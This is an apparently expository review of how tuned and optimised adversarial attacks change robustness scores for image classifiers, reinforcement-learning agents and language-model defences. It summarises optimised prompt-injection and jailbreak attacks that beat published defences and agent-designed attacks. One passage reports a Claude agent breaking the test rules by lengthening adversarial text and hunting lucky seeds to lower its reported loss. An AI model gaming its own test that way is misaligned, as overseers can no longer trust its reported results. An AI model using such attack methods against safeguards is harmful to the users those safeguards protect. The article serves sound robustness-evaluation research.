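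Nobody has measured how much NES's settings contributed to the drop to 17.7%. Yao and colleagues did not compare several NES settings on this network, and their search never varies the sampling width. Giving Square Attack the same 30 seconds per image and running NES at several sampling widths would separate the three causes.

Yao and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained k-WTA network at 8/255, where AutoAttack left 5.40% robust accuracy. AutoAttack probably did so well because it includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient, though they do not explain the result. When they removed NES from their search for this test, the search produced a sequence of three Square Attacks, each with a different loss, that left 2.31%. Square Attack was also the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on Croce and Hein's k-WTA network. The best gradient attack there left 32.34%, and FAB broke no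 images.

Square Attack moves pixels to the limits of the budget, so doubling the budget doubles the size of its moves and lets them cross more jumps. The larger budget also makes the attacker's task easier, which explains part of the difference between the two tests. The NES attacks left 17.7% of images correctly classified at 4/255 and 0.16% at 8/255. Yao and colleagues do not state whether the two tests used the same trained network. Even so, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at least 47% of images at 4/255 and about 5% at 8/255, so a fixed attack that works at one budget may fail at another.

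### Twenty-four defences by type

The table groups the 24 defences in Yao and colleagues' comparison by how they work. A negative number means that a defence had lower robust accuracy under the search than under AutoAttack.

| Type of defence | Number | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and close variants | 7 | −0.09 to +0.37 |
| Deterministic gradient obfuscation | 7 | −0.33 to −10.03 (−47.21 with the 30-second limit) |
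| Random components | 4 | −0.03 to −10.16 |
| Detectors that reject suspicious inputs | 3 | −3.13 to −38.10 (−50.77 with eight attacks) |
| Others, at about 5% or lower under AutoAttack | 3 | −0.20 to +0.01 |

The paper's headline range of 3 to 51 points on ten defences includes the two extended runs shown in brackets. With the usual limits, nine defences lost at least 3 points, and the largest loss was 38.

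**Adversarial training.** Tuning the attack changed measured robustness by at most 0.08 points for the five models that Yao and colleagues took from the top of RobustBench. That is within the noise of the search, since three runs on one of these models gave scores between 60.01% and 60.43%. Adversarial training usually leaves a loss surface whose gradient leads towards adversarial examples, so APGD already works well. For all five models, the search chose APGD with some choice of loss as the first attack.

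The change may be small partly because the search space was limited, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The five models also date from 2021 or earlier, so these results do not show whether the most robust models of 2025 and 2026 are equally insensitive to tuning.

**Gradient obfuscation.** Yao and colleagues added the same two defences to two existing models, so readers can see what each defence contributes. One combines JPEG compression with a "reverse sigmoid", a layer that distorts the gradient of the class scores. The other rotates each image by a random angle.

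| Version | Robust model: AutoAttack | Robust model: search | Weak model: AutoAttack | Weak model: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 60.04% | 60.01% | 5.15% | 5.16% |
| With JPEG and reverse sigmoid | 60.72% | 60.04% | 15.27% | 5.24% |
| With random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 22.29% | 13.45% |

JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid appear to triple the weak model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but almost all of that gain disappears under the search. The search removed both layers from its surrogate network, which tuning step sizes alone could not have done, and Yao and colleagues credit the attack's improvement mainly to removing the reverse sigmoid.

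Against randomised models, the search could average more gradients per step than AutoAttack does and repeat its attacks more often, so some of its extra strength came from extra computation. On the weak model with random rotation, its attack ran for 374 minutes, compared with 114 for AutoAttack. That model's accuracy under attack was still 13.45%, well above the 5.16% without rotation, so either rotation helps a little or the search still missed many adversarial examples.

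**Detectors.** An attack on a defence with a detector succeeds only if the model misclassifies the image and the detector accepts it. Apparent robustness fell most for confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which rejects images when the model is not confident. The standard cross-entropy attack lowers the probability of the correct class but does not necessarily make the model confident in any one wrong class. The search found a better loss for this purpose, the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the correct-class probability.

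This defence kept 77.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The search reduced that to 39.54% with three attacks, and a longer search reduced it to 26.87% with eight. The defence's developers had already reduced it to 31.6% by combining a hand-built attack with black-box ones. Their result suggests that AutoAttack overestimated robustness mostly because its attacks suited the detector poorly, and that an expert could have recognised this without a search.

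These differences can reverse a ranking. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, adversarially trained k-WTA seemed much more robust than a standard adversarially trained model, scoring 64.91% against 44.78%. After the searches, k-WTA scored 17.70% and the standard model 44.69%. The five RobustBench models, however, kept the same order under both methods. AutoAttack therefore seems reasonably safe for ranking models that differ mainly in their adversarial training, but not for comparing them with a new kind of defence.

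### Attacks that experts tune by hand

The k-WTA attack was one of 13 that Tramèr and colleagues built, each for a different defence published at a major machine-learning conference. They circumvented all 13 defences, even though nearly all the original evaluations had included attacks designed for the defence being tested.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" sorts its changes to attacks into six themes. One theme, trying other algorithms and better settings for a given loss, applied to five of the 13 defences. It was the only theme for one of them, an ensemble trained to make its members disagree. Other themes included choosing a loss that better reflects whether the attack succeeds, and attacking the most important part of a complicated defence. A search limited to step sizes and sample counts would probably have missed most of these weaknesses.

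Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate attacks of this kind. Later results from Yao and colleagues weaken that conclusion. Even without NES, their search came within about 3 points of the hand-built attack on a detector (3.07% against 0%) and on k-WTA (2.31% against 0.16%). These results do not overturn the conclusion, because some of the components the search combined came from earlier hand-built attacks.

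### Logit pairing and a grid search over PGD settings

Changing only the settings of PGD overturned the robustness result for logit pairing. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar class scores (logits) to pairs of images. In the main version, each pair consists of an image and an adversarial example made from it. They reported that this raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that take less compute and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing pairs ordinary images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

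Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a grid search over PGD's step size and number of steps, then restarted the attack from many random points. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at a budget of 0.3. The default attack takes 40 steps, each 1/30 of the budget, while the tuned one takes 200 steps, each about two-thirds of the budget.

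| Model | Default, one run | Tuned, one run | Tuned, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Taking more and larger steps lowered the score for logit squeezing by about 32 points, and adding 10,000 restarts lowered it by another 34. Mosbach and colleagues did not run the default attack with that many restarts, so some of the second drop might have occurred without any tuning. The full attack takes 2 million gradient steps per image, 50,000 times as many as the default.

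The restarts helped because these methods can give the loss many local maxima. PGD climbs to the nearest one, which may not be high enough to change the model's answer. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

Estimating the gradient from queries helped less against logit squeezing than against k-WTA. One run of SPSA, a close relative of NES, left the defence with 54.1% accuracy, while one run of tuned PGD left it with 39.0%. An estimated gradient can lead to the same poor local maximum as an exact one, unless the probes are wide enough to smooth it out.

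The ranking of the defences also changed. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing had the highest robust accuracy of the eight models under default PGD (27.0%) but one of the lowest under the strongest attack (1.7%). On MNIST, adding adversarial logit pairing to full adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.4 points under the default attack and to lower it by 2.3 points under the strongest.

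For a model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Adversarial logit pairing still had some benefit on CIFAR-10, where the model that combined it with ordinary training kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 6.7% for full adversarial training.

Poor default attack settings also made adversarially trained models look more robust than they were. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 16/255, the fully adversarially trained model's accuracy fell from 16.0% under a ten-step attack to 6.7% under the strongest one. Yao and colleagues found only tiny changes for such models, but their baseline was AutoAttack, which is much stronger than ten steps of PGD.

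### What AutoAttack found in published defences

A fixed attack can also expose weak evaluations if its settings are better than those the defenders used. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack by testing it on 49 deterministic models from published defences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the figure its developers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts. In a separate test of randomised defences, AutoAttack lowered all nine scores, seven of them by more than 10 points.

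The PGD runs that Croce and Hein compared with APGD show which of these defences are sensitive to the step size. The table gives robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 models at a budget ε of 8/255, using the difference of logits ratio loss and no momentum:

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.49% | 46.30% | 48.13% | 44.04% |
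| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 60.98% | 60.88% | 62.41% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 59.16% | 56.77% | 46.72% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% | 29.35% |
| Restricting the network's hidden features | 22.16% | 17.10% | 4.90% | 0.28% |

Changing the step size changes the score by less than 2 points for the first two models and by 12 to 23 points for the other three. On those three, AutoAttack also finds many more adversarial examples than PGD does at any of the three step sizes. Two of the three have "adversarial training" or a similar phrase in their names, so a model with that label can still be sensitive to attack settings.

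Tuning the step size sometimes makes no difference because the attack uses the wrong loss. One defence that replaces the usual training loss kept about 86% robust accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy, whatever the step size and with or without momentum. When Croce and Hein instead used the gap between the logits of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, robust accuracy fell below 2% under every version of PGD. A grid search over step sizes with cross-entropy would have made the model look very robust, although AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 0%.

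Another model produced logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

AutoAttack also changed the ranking of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. The model with the highest published robust accuracy, 68.7%, fell to 17th with 36.45%. The second-ranked model, at 66.9%, fell to 22nd with 26.93%. The model trained with extra unlabelled images lost only 3 points and moved from third to first.

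## Does the same problem appear outside image classifiers?

Attack settings also affect robustness scores for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested six defences for such agents against 432 versions of one attack that differed only in their settings. The settings that were strongest against one defence were mostly not the strongest against another. Language-model defences have a similar problem, because many developers test them only against a fixed list of attacks.

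### One attack with 432 settings

The agents in this study control simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. At each moment, an agent reads the robot's sensors and sets how hard to drive each joint. The attacker can alter every sensor reading by up to ε, much as an attacker on an image classifier alters pixels. One bad movement may reduce the reward only slightly, so a strong attack has to work towards lasting damage, such as a fall.

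The attack, called PA-AD, uses a second neural network, the director. The attacker trains the director by reinforcement learning while the agent stays fixed:

1. The director receives the true sensor readings and outputs a harmful action.
2. A single gradient step (FGSM) finds altered readings, within the budget, that push the agent towards that action.
3. The agent acts on the altered readings, and the director receives the agent's reward with its sign reversed.

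Over two million steps, the director learns which actions reduce the agent's total reward, or return. If it learns badly, the agent looks robust.

The attack's settings control how the director learns. Andam and colleagues tried six learning rates for the director, six for the network that predicts its future reward, two activation functions, three strengths of a bonus for varied actions, and two limits on the size of each update, which makes 432 combinations.

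For each defence, they took the 5% of settings that left the agent with the lowest return, which is about 22 of the 432. They compared these sets with the Jaccard similarity, the number of settings in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two defences share 5 of their 22 strongest settings, the similarity is 5/39, or 0.13. Two sets drawn at random would score about 0.03, and identical sets would score 1. Andam and colleagues found low similarity across the six defences and concluded that a tester has to tune the attack for each one.

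The measure doesn't show how much attack strength a tester loses by reusing settings. The 22 best settings for one defence could rank 23rd to 44th against another and still be almost as strong. Reinforcement learning gives different results from run to run, so some of the mismatch may be due to chance. Running the search twice against the same defence and measuring the overlap would show how much.

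The choice of attack algorithm mattered too. Andam and colleagues also used SA-RL, in which the attacker's network outputs the altered readings directly, and Robust SARSA, which trains a network to estimate the reward each action will lead to. With three random seeds for each setting, every defence faced 2,328 attackers. The table gives the lowest return under each attack for three defences of Walker2d, a two-legged robot. Advis is the researchers' own defence.

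| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |

A tester who used only SA-RL, even with all 200 of its settings, would have ranked PA-ATLA far above Advis. Across all three attacks, however, Advis has the higher minimum return, 2,155 against 1,624. These returns have standard deviations of well over 1,000, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also used the full set of attackers to choose each defence's training settings, which probably makes all the published scores somewhat optimistic.

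### Conditional value at risk

Andam and colleagues also object to averaging an agent's return over all attackers. When they ranked five agents by mean or median return, an agent that collapsed under some attackers came first, ahead of one that never collapsed. They propose using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of attackers.

Suppose that ten attackers leave two agents with these returns:

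- **Agent A:** 100, 900, 3,800, 3,900, 4,000, 4,000, 4,100, 4,100, 4,200, 4,200
- **Agent B:** 2,400, 2,600, 2,800, 2,900, 3,000, 3,000, 3,100, 3,200, 3,300, 3,400

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Mean (CVaR with α = 1) | 3,330 | 2,970 |
| CVaR with α = 0.5 | 2,540 | 2,740 |
| CVaR with α = 0.2 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Minimum (CVaR with α = 0.1) | 100 | 2,400 |

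Agent A does better than Agent B against a typical attacker but much worse against the strongest ones. The choice of α therefore depends on how much harm a rare failure would do. It changed a ranking in the study on Walker2d, where Advis beat SA-Reg when α was 0.02 or less but lost to it at higher values.

The minimum is the natural score for worst-case robustness, and it corresponds to the best single attack setting in a test of an image classifier. CVaR is less sensitive to one lucky run, but it depends on which attackers the tester includes. Adding 432 useless settings to the grid would leave the minimum unchanged, but it would double the number of attackers in the worst 5%, which would bring in milder attacks and make the agent look more robust.

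Averaging can also hide failures within a single attack. Andam and colleagues summarise the 1,000 runs under each attacker by their interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. An agent that falls over in a fifth of its runs could therefore get the same score as one that never falls.

Against PA-ATLA, random searches with 7 to 56 settings for Robust SARSA never found a stronger attack than the full grid of 144 did, but they approached its strength as the number of settings grew. A smaller search could therefore save a lot of computing, since testing the six defences took about 8,300 CPU-hours for each robot.

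### Optimised attacks on language-model defences

Researchers have proposed many defences against two kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's interests. Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of attack texts that worked on earlier models.

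Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, optimised attacks against each of 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the optimised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that use the prompt to keep the model on the user's task, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with optimised ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of four filters that look for suspicious text, let through 71% of the optimised attacks.

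It is harder to tell whether an attack has succeeded on a language model than on an image classifier. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but researchers often use another model to judge a language model's output, and an attack can fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

Later tests also found large gaps between fixed and optimised attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed benchmarks often overestimate protection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that optimised attacks had success rates of up to 50% against the defences PIGuard, MetaSecAlign and MELON, while fixed attacks had low success rates against all three. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% to 96% against the same defences. The two tests used different models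 and cases, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that even an attack optimised for a defence can miss many of its weaknesses.

Optimising an attack sometimes achieves very little. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents, tried AutoDojo's attack on one model and found that it barely improved on the original fixed attacks. The paper left this result out of its robustness tests because the attack was too weak to test the defence properly. *RAISED* (2026) describes a case where the optimiser got no signal to tell better attacks from worse ones. The paper states that the failed run is not evidence of robustness, and it claims robustness only to fixed attacks. Both decisions make sense because a failed attack gives only an upper bound on robustness.

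In the most detailed follow-up, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to search for prompt injections in 100 simulated tasks, varying the model that powered the attacking agents. The table shows the share of tasks in which each defending model resisted every attempt.

| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
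|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |

A test with either of the weaker attackers would have made Gemini 4 Argon seem completely robust. Changing the attacking model lowered its score by 13 points at the same number of attempts, and allowing more attempts lowered it by another 21.

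Letting the attackers reuse what had worked in earlier tasks mattered even more. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Gemini 4 Argon's attacks in 35% of tasks when Argon had no prepared strategies, but in only 5% when the attackers could reuse earlier successes.

Fixed attacks would have made recent Gemini models look much more robust. Attacks that people devised in an earlier public competition succeed against them less than 1% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse, and switched off the protections that normally surround the models.

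### Tuned settings or new attacks?

Nasr and colleagues say that they tuned and scaled up known techniques rather than proposing a fundamentally new attack. But they changed much more than numerical settings. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. Against filters, they also gave the attack the filter's confidence score, and they set no tight limit on computation. Their approach is closer to Yao and colleagues' search over algorithms, losses and settings than to a search over step sizes.

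The fixed attacks are also a much weaker baseline than an untuned attack on an image classifier. PGD with poor settings still searches for a weakness in the model being tested. Using a fixed list of texts involves no search, so it is more like reusing adversarial examples made for a different network. Most of the rise from near zero to above 90% may therefore come from adding a search rather than from tuning its settings. To measure the effect of settings, researchers would have to run the same search with default and tuned settings against the same defence.

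In one case, against MELON, the attack's success rate rose from 76% with no information about how the defence worked to 95% with full knowledge of it. This 19-point increase comes from a change in the threat model, which gave the attacker more information.

People still found attacks that the automated search missed. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while entrants in a contest with more than 500 participants collectively broke every case. The human figure counts a case as broken if anyone broke it, so a fair comparison would also combine the results of many different automated searches.

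### Can AI agents design the attack?

When they introduced their search tool in 2021, Yao and colleagues wrote that finding truly new attacks was "currently out of reach for fully automated techniques". AI agents that write code are not limited to parts supplied by people, so they could in principle find such attacks.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such agents can break published defences for image classifiers. It includes 51 implementations from real research code and 24 from a teaching course, which are much easier to read. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the usual budget. The benchmark counts a defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This standard is loose for a defence that claims 80% robust accuracy, but no attack can meet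 it if a model's true robust accuracy is more than half its ordinary accuracy.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best agent on research code broke 11 of the 51 defences. Most of its failures came before tuning could matter. It got 31 defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and a multi-step attack work on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. The agents never found the right remedy for defences that obfuscated their gradients.

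Results improved within months. In the July version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in research code, and that a group of agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the teaching exercises. These figures are for 2025 models and probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show whether agents can invent attacks, because an agent can break many of the defences by applying a known attack correctly to unfamiliar code. *Claudini* tests this more directly by having agents rewrite the attack algorithm itself, starting from a library of 33 existing attacks on language models. For comparison, the researchers tuned the best 25 of these attacks with 100 trials of Bayesian optimisation each.

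The sixth version of Claude Opus 4.6's attack beat the best of those 2,500 trials, and by version 82 its loss was ten times lower. The Bayesian search also overfitted. Its loss kept falling on the tuning examples but stopped improving on new ones. The agents' best attacks succeeded every time against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, which the agents had not seen during development, while the best tuned attack succeeded 82% of the time.

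The agents mostly recombined and retuned existing methods, and the few new ideas they added were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. They depended heavily on earlier human work. When Claude started with one old attack and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. The researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm, which fits what Yao and colleagues wrote in 2021. But the researchers regard their result as a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because the agents had to run a complete attack to test each idea.

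Agents can also break the rules of the test, which an ordinary search over settings cannot do if its ranges respect the threat model. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began making the adversarial text longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. The reported loss fell sharply, but the attack did not improve on new examples.

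## What does tuning cost, and how should a tuned evaluation be run and reported?

A search over attack settings can take less compute than the attack it tunes, or hundreds of times more. The difference depends mainly on how many images the tester then attacks, because the search takes the same compute regardless of that number.

### Counting the queries

An NES attack with 50 steps and 1,000 samples per step uses 50,000 queries per image. A search that tries 64 groups of settings on 100 images makes 64 × 100 × 50,000 = 320 million queries before the real attack starts. Attacking 10,000 test images then takes 500 million queries, so the search adds 64% to the number of queries. Attacking ten images takes 500,000 queries, so the search uses 640 times as many queries as the attack.

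The queries per image cancel out of this comparison. If the search runs K trials on n images each, the final attack covers N images, and every run takes about as long as any other, then

$$\frac{\text{cost of the search}}{\text{cost of the attack}} = \frac{Kn}{N}$$

The table applies this to the two searches that earlier sections described, counting one run for each image attacked.

| Search | Runs in the search | Images in the final attack | Search cost ÷ attack cost |
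|---|---|---|---|
| NES example, whole test set | 6,400 | 10,000 | 0.64 |
| NES example, ten targets | 6,400 | 10 | 640 |
| Yao and colleagues, first of three attacks | 11,200 | 10,000 | 1.12 |
| Mura and colleagues, 12 searches | 49,152 | 1,000 | 49 |

### Measured search times

Mura and colleagues timed one run of their attack on a batch of 128 images at 7.5 seconds, and a search of 32 trials at 263 seconds. The attack runs took 239 of those seconds. Fitting the Gaussian process and choosing the next settings took about 23 seconds, or 0.7 seconds per trial, so switching to random search would have saved less than a tenth of the time.

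At that speed, their 12 searches per model take about 53 minutes, while a final attack on 1,000 images takes about one minute.

Most of those searches were unnecessary on CIFAR-10. One combination (plain gradient descent, a step size that falls along a cosine curve, and the difference of logits ratio loss) came first on six of the nine models and in the top three on the others. On the tuning images, its median perturbation was never more than 0.7% above the best. A tester could have searched that combination alone, in under five minutes. This would have worked less well on ImageNet, where the same combination was 6% behind the best on one model and outside the top three on the other two.

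Yao and colleagues calculate that their search takes at most 4/3 of the time they allow for the attack. With a limit of T seconds per image for each attack, three attacks on 10,000 images are allowed 30,000T seconds in total. Each search starts with 64 trials on 100 images, which take up to 6,400T seconds. Every later round of successive halving takes half as long as the one before, so all the rounds together take less than twice as long as the first. Three searches therefore take at most 2 × 3 × 6,400T = 38,400T seconds, or 1.28 times the allowance.

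The allowance is much longer than the attacks took. Over the 24 defences, at the usual limits, the searches took about 192 hours and the attacks they found took 65. For a single defence, the search took between 1.6 and 21 times as long as the attack. The chosen attacks often finish well within the limit, and the second and third run only on images where the first failed. The search, however, also has to run the slow candidates it will reject.

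The paper describes its attacks as typically twice as fast as AutoAttack on the 14 defences where the two were about equally strong, but that comparison leaves out the search time. With the search included, the tool took 256 hours over all 24 defences, about 2.4 times as long as AutoAttack's 109 hours.

### Who can afford a search?

An evaluator who has the model needs only computing time to tune an attack. Yao and colleagues used 256 hours on a single RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018, which is less than 11 hours per defence. That is little compared with the time it takes to train a robust model, so computing time alone is a poor reason for the developers of a new defence to skip tuning.

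An outside attacker has to send every trial to someone else's service. If the service charged a dollar per thousand queries, the 320 million queries in the NES search above would cost $320,000, and attacking ten images with the tuned attack would cost $500. The service might also detect so many unusual queries.

Such an attacker can use fewer queries in two ways. One is to use an attack that adjusts its settings while it runs, which needs no separate trials. The other is to run the trials on the target images themselves, so that any success during the search is already a successful attack on a target. With ten targets, 64 trials would take at most 32 million queries, and fewer if the attacker drops each image once an attack on it succeeds.

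The attacker can also tune on a substitute, their own network that does a similar job. Yatsura and colleagues' controllers, trained on one robust model, worked on 16 others, which suggests that some tuning carries over. But the substitute has to resemble the target. *RobustBlack* tested this for attacks that build adversarial examples on the attacker's own networks. Against strongly defended ImageNet models, switching from ordinary to adversarially trained substitutes raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on average. One attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on the same target. Against an undefended model, the same switch lowered the success rate by 35 points on average.

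These figures are for adversarial examples, not settings, and a good step size may carry over more easily than a perturbation does. Still, an attacker who tunes a sampling width on an ordinary network with a smooth loss could easily choose the wrong width for a network with a jagged loss.

### The best of 64 settings on 100 images

A search picks the settings with the best result, and the best result is partly luck. Suppose that 64 groups of settings are equally good and each breaks 50% of all possible images. On a random sample of 100 images, the standard error of each success rate is 5 points. If the 64 errors were independent, the highest measured success rate would be about 2.3 standard errors above the average, or about 62%. On 1,000 images, it would be about 54%.

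In practice the errors are correlated, because every trial usually runs on the same images and an easy image is easy for nearly all settings. Only images on which the settings disagree can affect how they rank. The correlation reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

Tuning an attack doesn't make a deterministic model look less robust than it is, because every image the attack breaks is a genuine counterexample. The score cannot fall below the true robust accuracy on the tested images, so its average over random samples cannot fall below the true robust accuracy on all images.

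The search does distort the estimate of how well the chosen settings will work on other images. This matters when someone claims that one attack is stronger than another, or compares two models after searches of different sizes. In these cases, the tester should fix the settings and then attack new images, as Mura and colleagues did when they tuned on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and tested on another 1,000.

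Even then, the final comparison can depend on a choice made using the test results. Mura and colleagues ran the three best combinations for each model on the test images and compared them with APGD under two losses. If we take the lowest robust accuracy on each side, their attack beats APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models. If we instead compare only the combination that ranked first in tuning with APGD using the difference of logits ratio loss, their attack wins on four models, loses on four and ties on one. Several of these margins are a single image in 1,000. The best-of-three figures are valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, but weak evidence that the tuned attack is better than APGD.

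Yao and colleagues drew their search images from the same 10,000 on which they reported results. This overlap probably had little effect on the reported results, since the first search used only 400 of the images. Even if the winning attack's success rate were 12 percentage points too high on those 400, the overall score would change by less than half a point.

### Lucky successes against randomised models

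A single wrong answer from a model with random components proves little. If the model gets an altered image wrong with probability q each time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in k tries is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With q = 5%, the probability of at least one success in 64 tries is 96%. Even if the image is unaltered, a model that misreads it 2% of the time has a 73% chance of misreading it at least once in 64 tries. A search that counts a success in any trial would score this as an attack that works on most images.

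The remedy is to measure the error rate separately from the search. Once the attack has produced its final image, the tester submits it again, say 100 times, and reports how often the model gets it wrong, leaving out all answers from the search. Whether 5 errors in 100 amount to a successful attack depends on the threat model. They would be enough for an attacker who can resubmit freely and needs to get past a filter once, but not for one who has a single try.

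A defence can also depend on a secret that stays the same after deployment. It then gives the same output for the same input, so one check against the real secret is enough, but the attacker has to search without knowing the secret.

### A protocol for tuned evaluations

The steps below combine Carlini and colleagues' advice from 2019 with the practice of the later papers on tuning.

1. State the threat model, including whether any query limit covers the trial runs.
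2. Run a standard fixed attack, and run the attack to be tuned with its default settings and the same number of attempts that the tuned version will get.
3. Check for signs that the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.
4. Search separately for each model, over ranges that include the defaults.
5. Fix the settings and attack fresh images.
6. Report robust accuracy under the best single setting and under the worst case for each image.
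7. Publish the ranges, the number of trials, the chosen settings, the search time, the code and the altered images.
8. Give a proved lower bound on robust accuracy if one exists.

The third step can save a lot of wasted searching. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, list six signs that a tester can measure:

- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's output is unstable around the current point.
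- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one.
- The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
- The attack broke a substitute for the model but not the model itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Only the fourth problem calls mainly for more steps or a different step size. The others need a different loss, a substitute for the troublesome layer, averaged gradients or a corrected program, and a search over step sizes would not fix them. Carlini and colleagues add some simple comparisons. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and an attack with access to the gradient should beat one without it.

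The search ranges published in HO-FMN illustrate what can go wrong at the fourth step. Five of the 27 best combinations for CIFAR-10 had an initial step size of exactly 8/255, the lowest value allowed. On one ImageNet model, the best combination had its step size, momentum and damping all at their upper limits. A tester who sees this should widen the range and search again. The ranges also excluded the original attack's default settings. They required a "weight decay" of at least 0.01, which pulls the perturbation back towards zero at every step. The original attack has no such term, so the search could not have returned the default even if it had been best. Readers can spot these problems only because Mura and colleagues published the ranges.

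A single tuned score does not show whether the search had finished. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its number of steps, to see whether the curve levels off, and the same plot works for trials. After a random search with T trials, sort the robust accuracies from lowest to highest, R₍₁₎ to R₍T₎. The expected best result from only k of those trials is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T-k+1} R_{(i)}\,\binom{T-i}{k-1}\Big/\binom{T}{k}$$

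Suppose that five trials left 40%, 54%, 55%, 58% and 60%. The expected best is 53.4% after one trial, 49.0% after two, 45.7% after three, 42.8% after four and 40% after all five. The curve is still falling by about 3 points per trial, so a sixth trial could well lower it again. If the lowest result had been 53%, the curve would have been nearly flat by the end. (The formula does not suit Bayesian optimisation, where each trial depends on the earlier ones. There the tester has to repeat the whole search from several starting points.)

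Such a plot should also show the amount of computing, since a longer search can lower the score much further, as it did for one detector Yao and colleagues tested.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend showing robust accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets, and how long that takes depends on the attack. Mura and colleagues' attack produced the whole curve for a batch of 128 images in one run of about 5 seconds. To find the smallest perturbations with APGD, they had to repeat it five times with different budgets, which took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a slightly larger median perturbation size.

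A proved lower bound on the score limits how much it could fall with more tuning, as it did for the MNIST model in the first section. Even a weak bound lets readers see how much is still uncertain.

### The case for a fixed test

Because a fixed attack is the same test for everyone, two laboratories that run AutoAttack on the same model should get almost the same result. Their results may differ more if each tunes its own attack. The developers of a defence also have a reason to stop searching early, since a weaker attack makes their defence look more robust.

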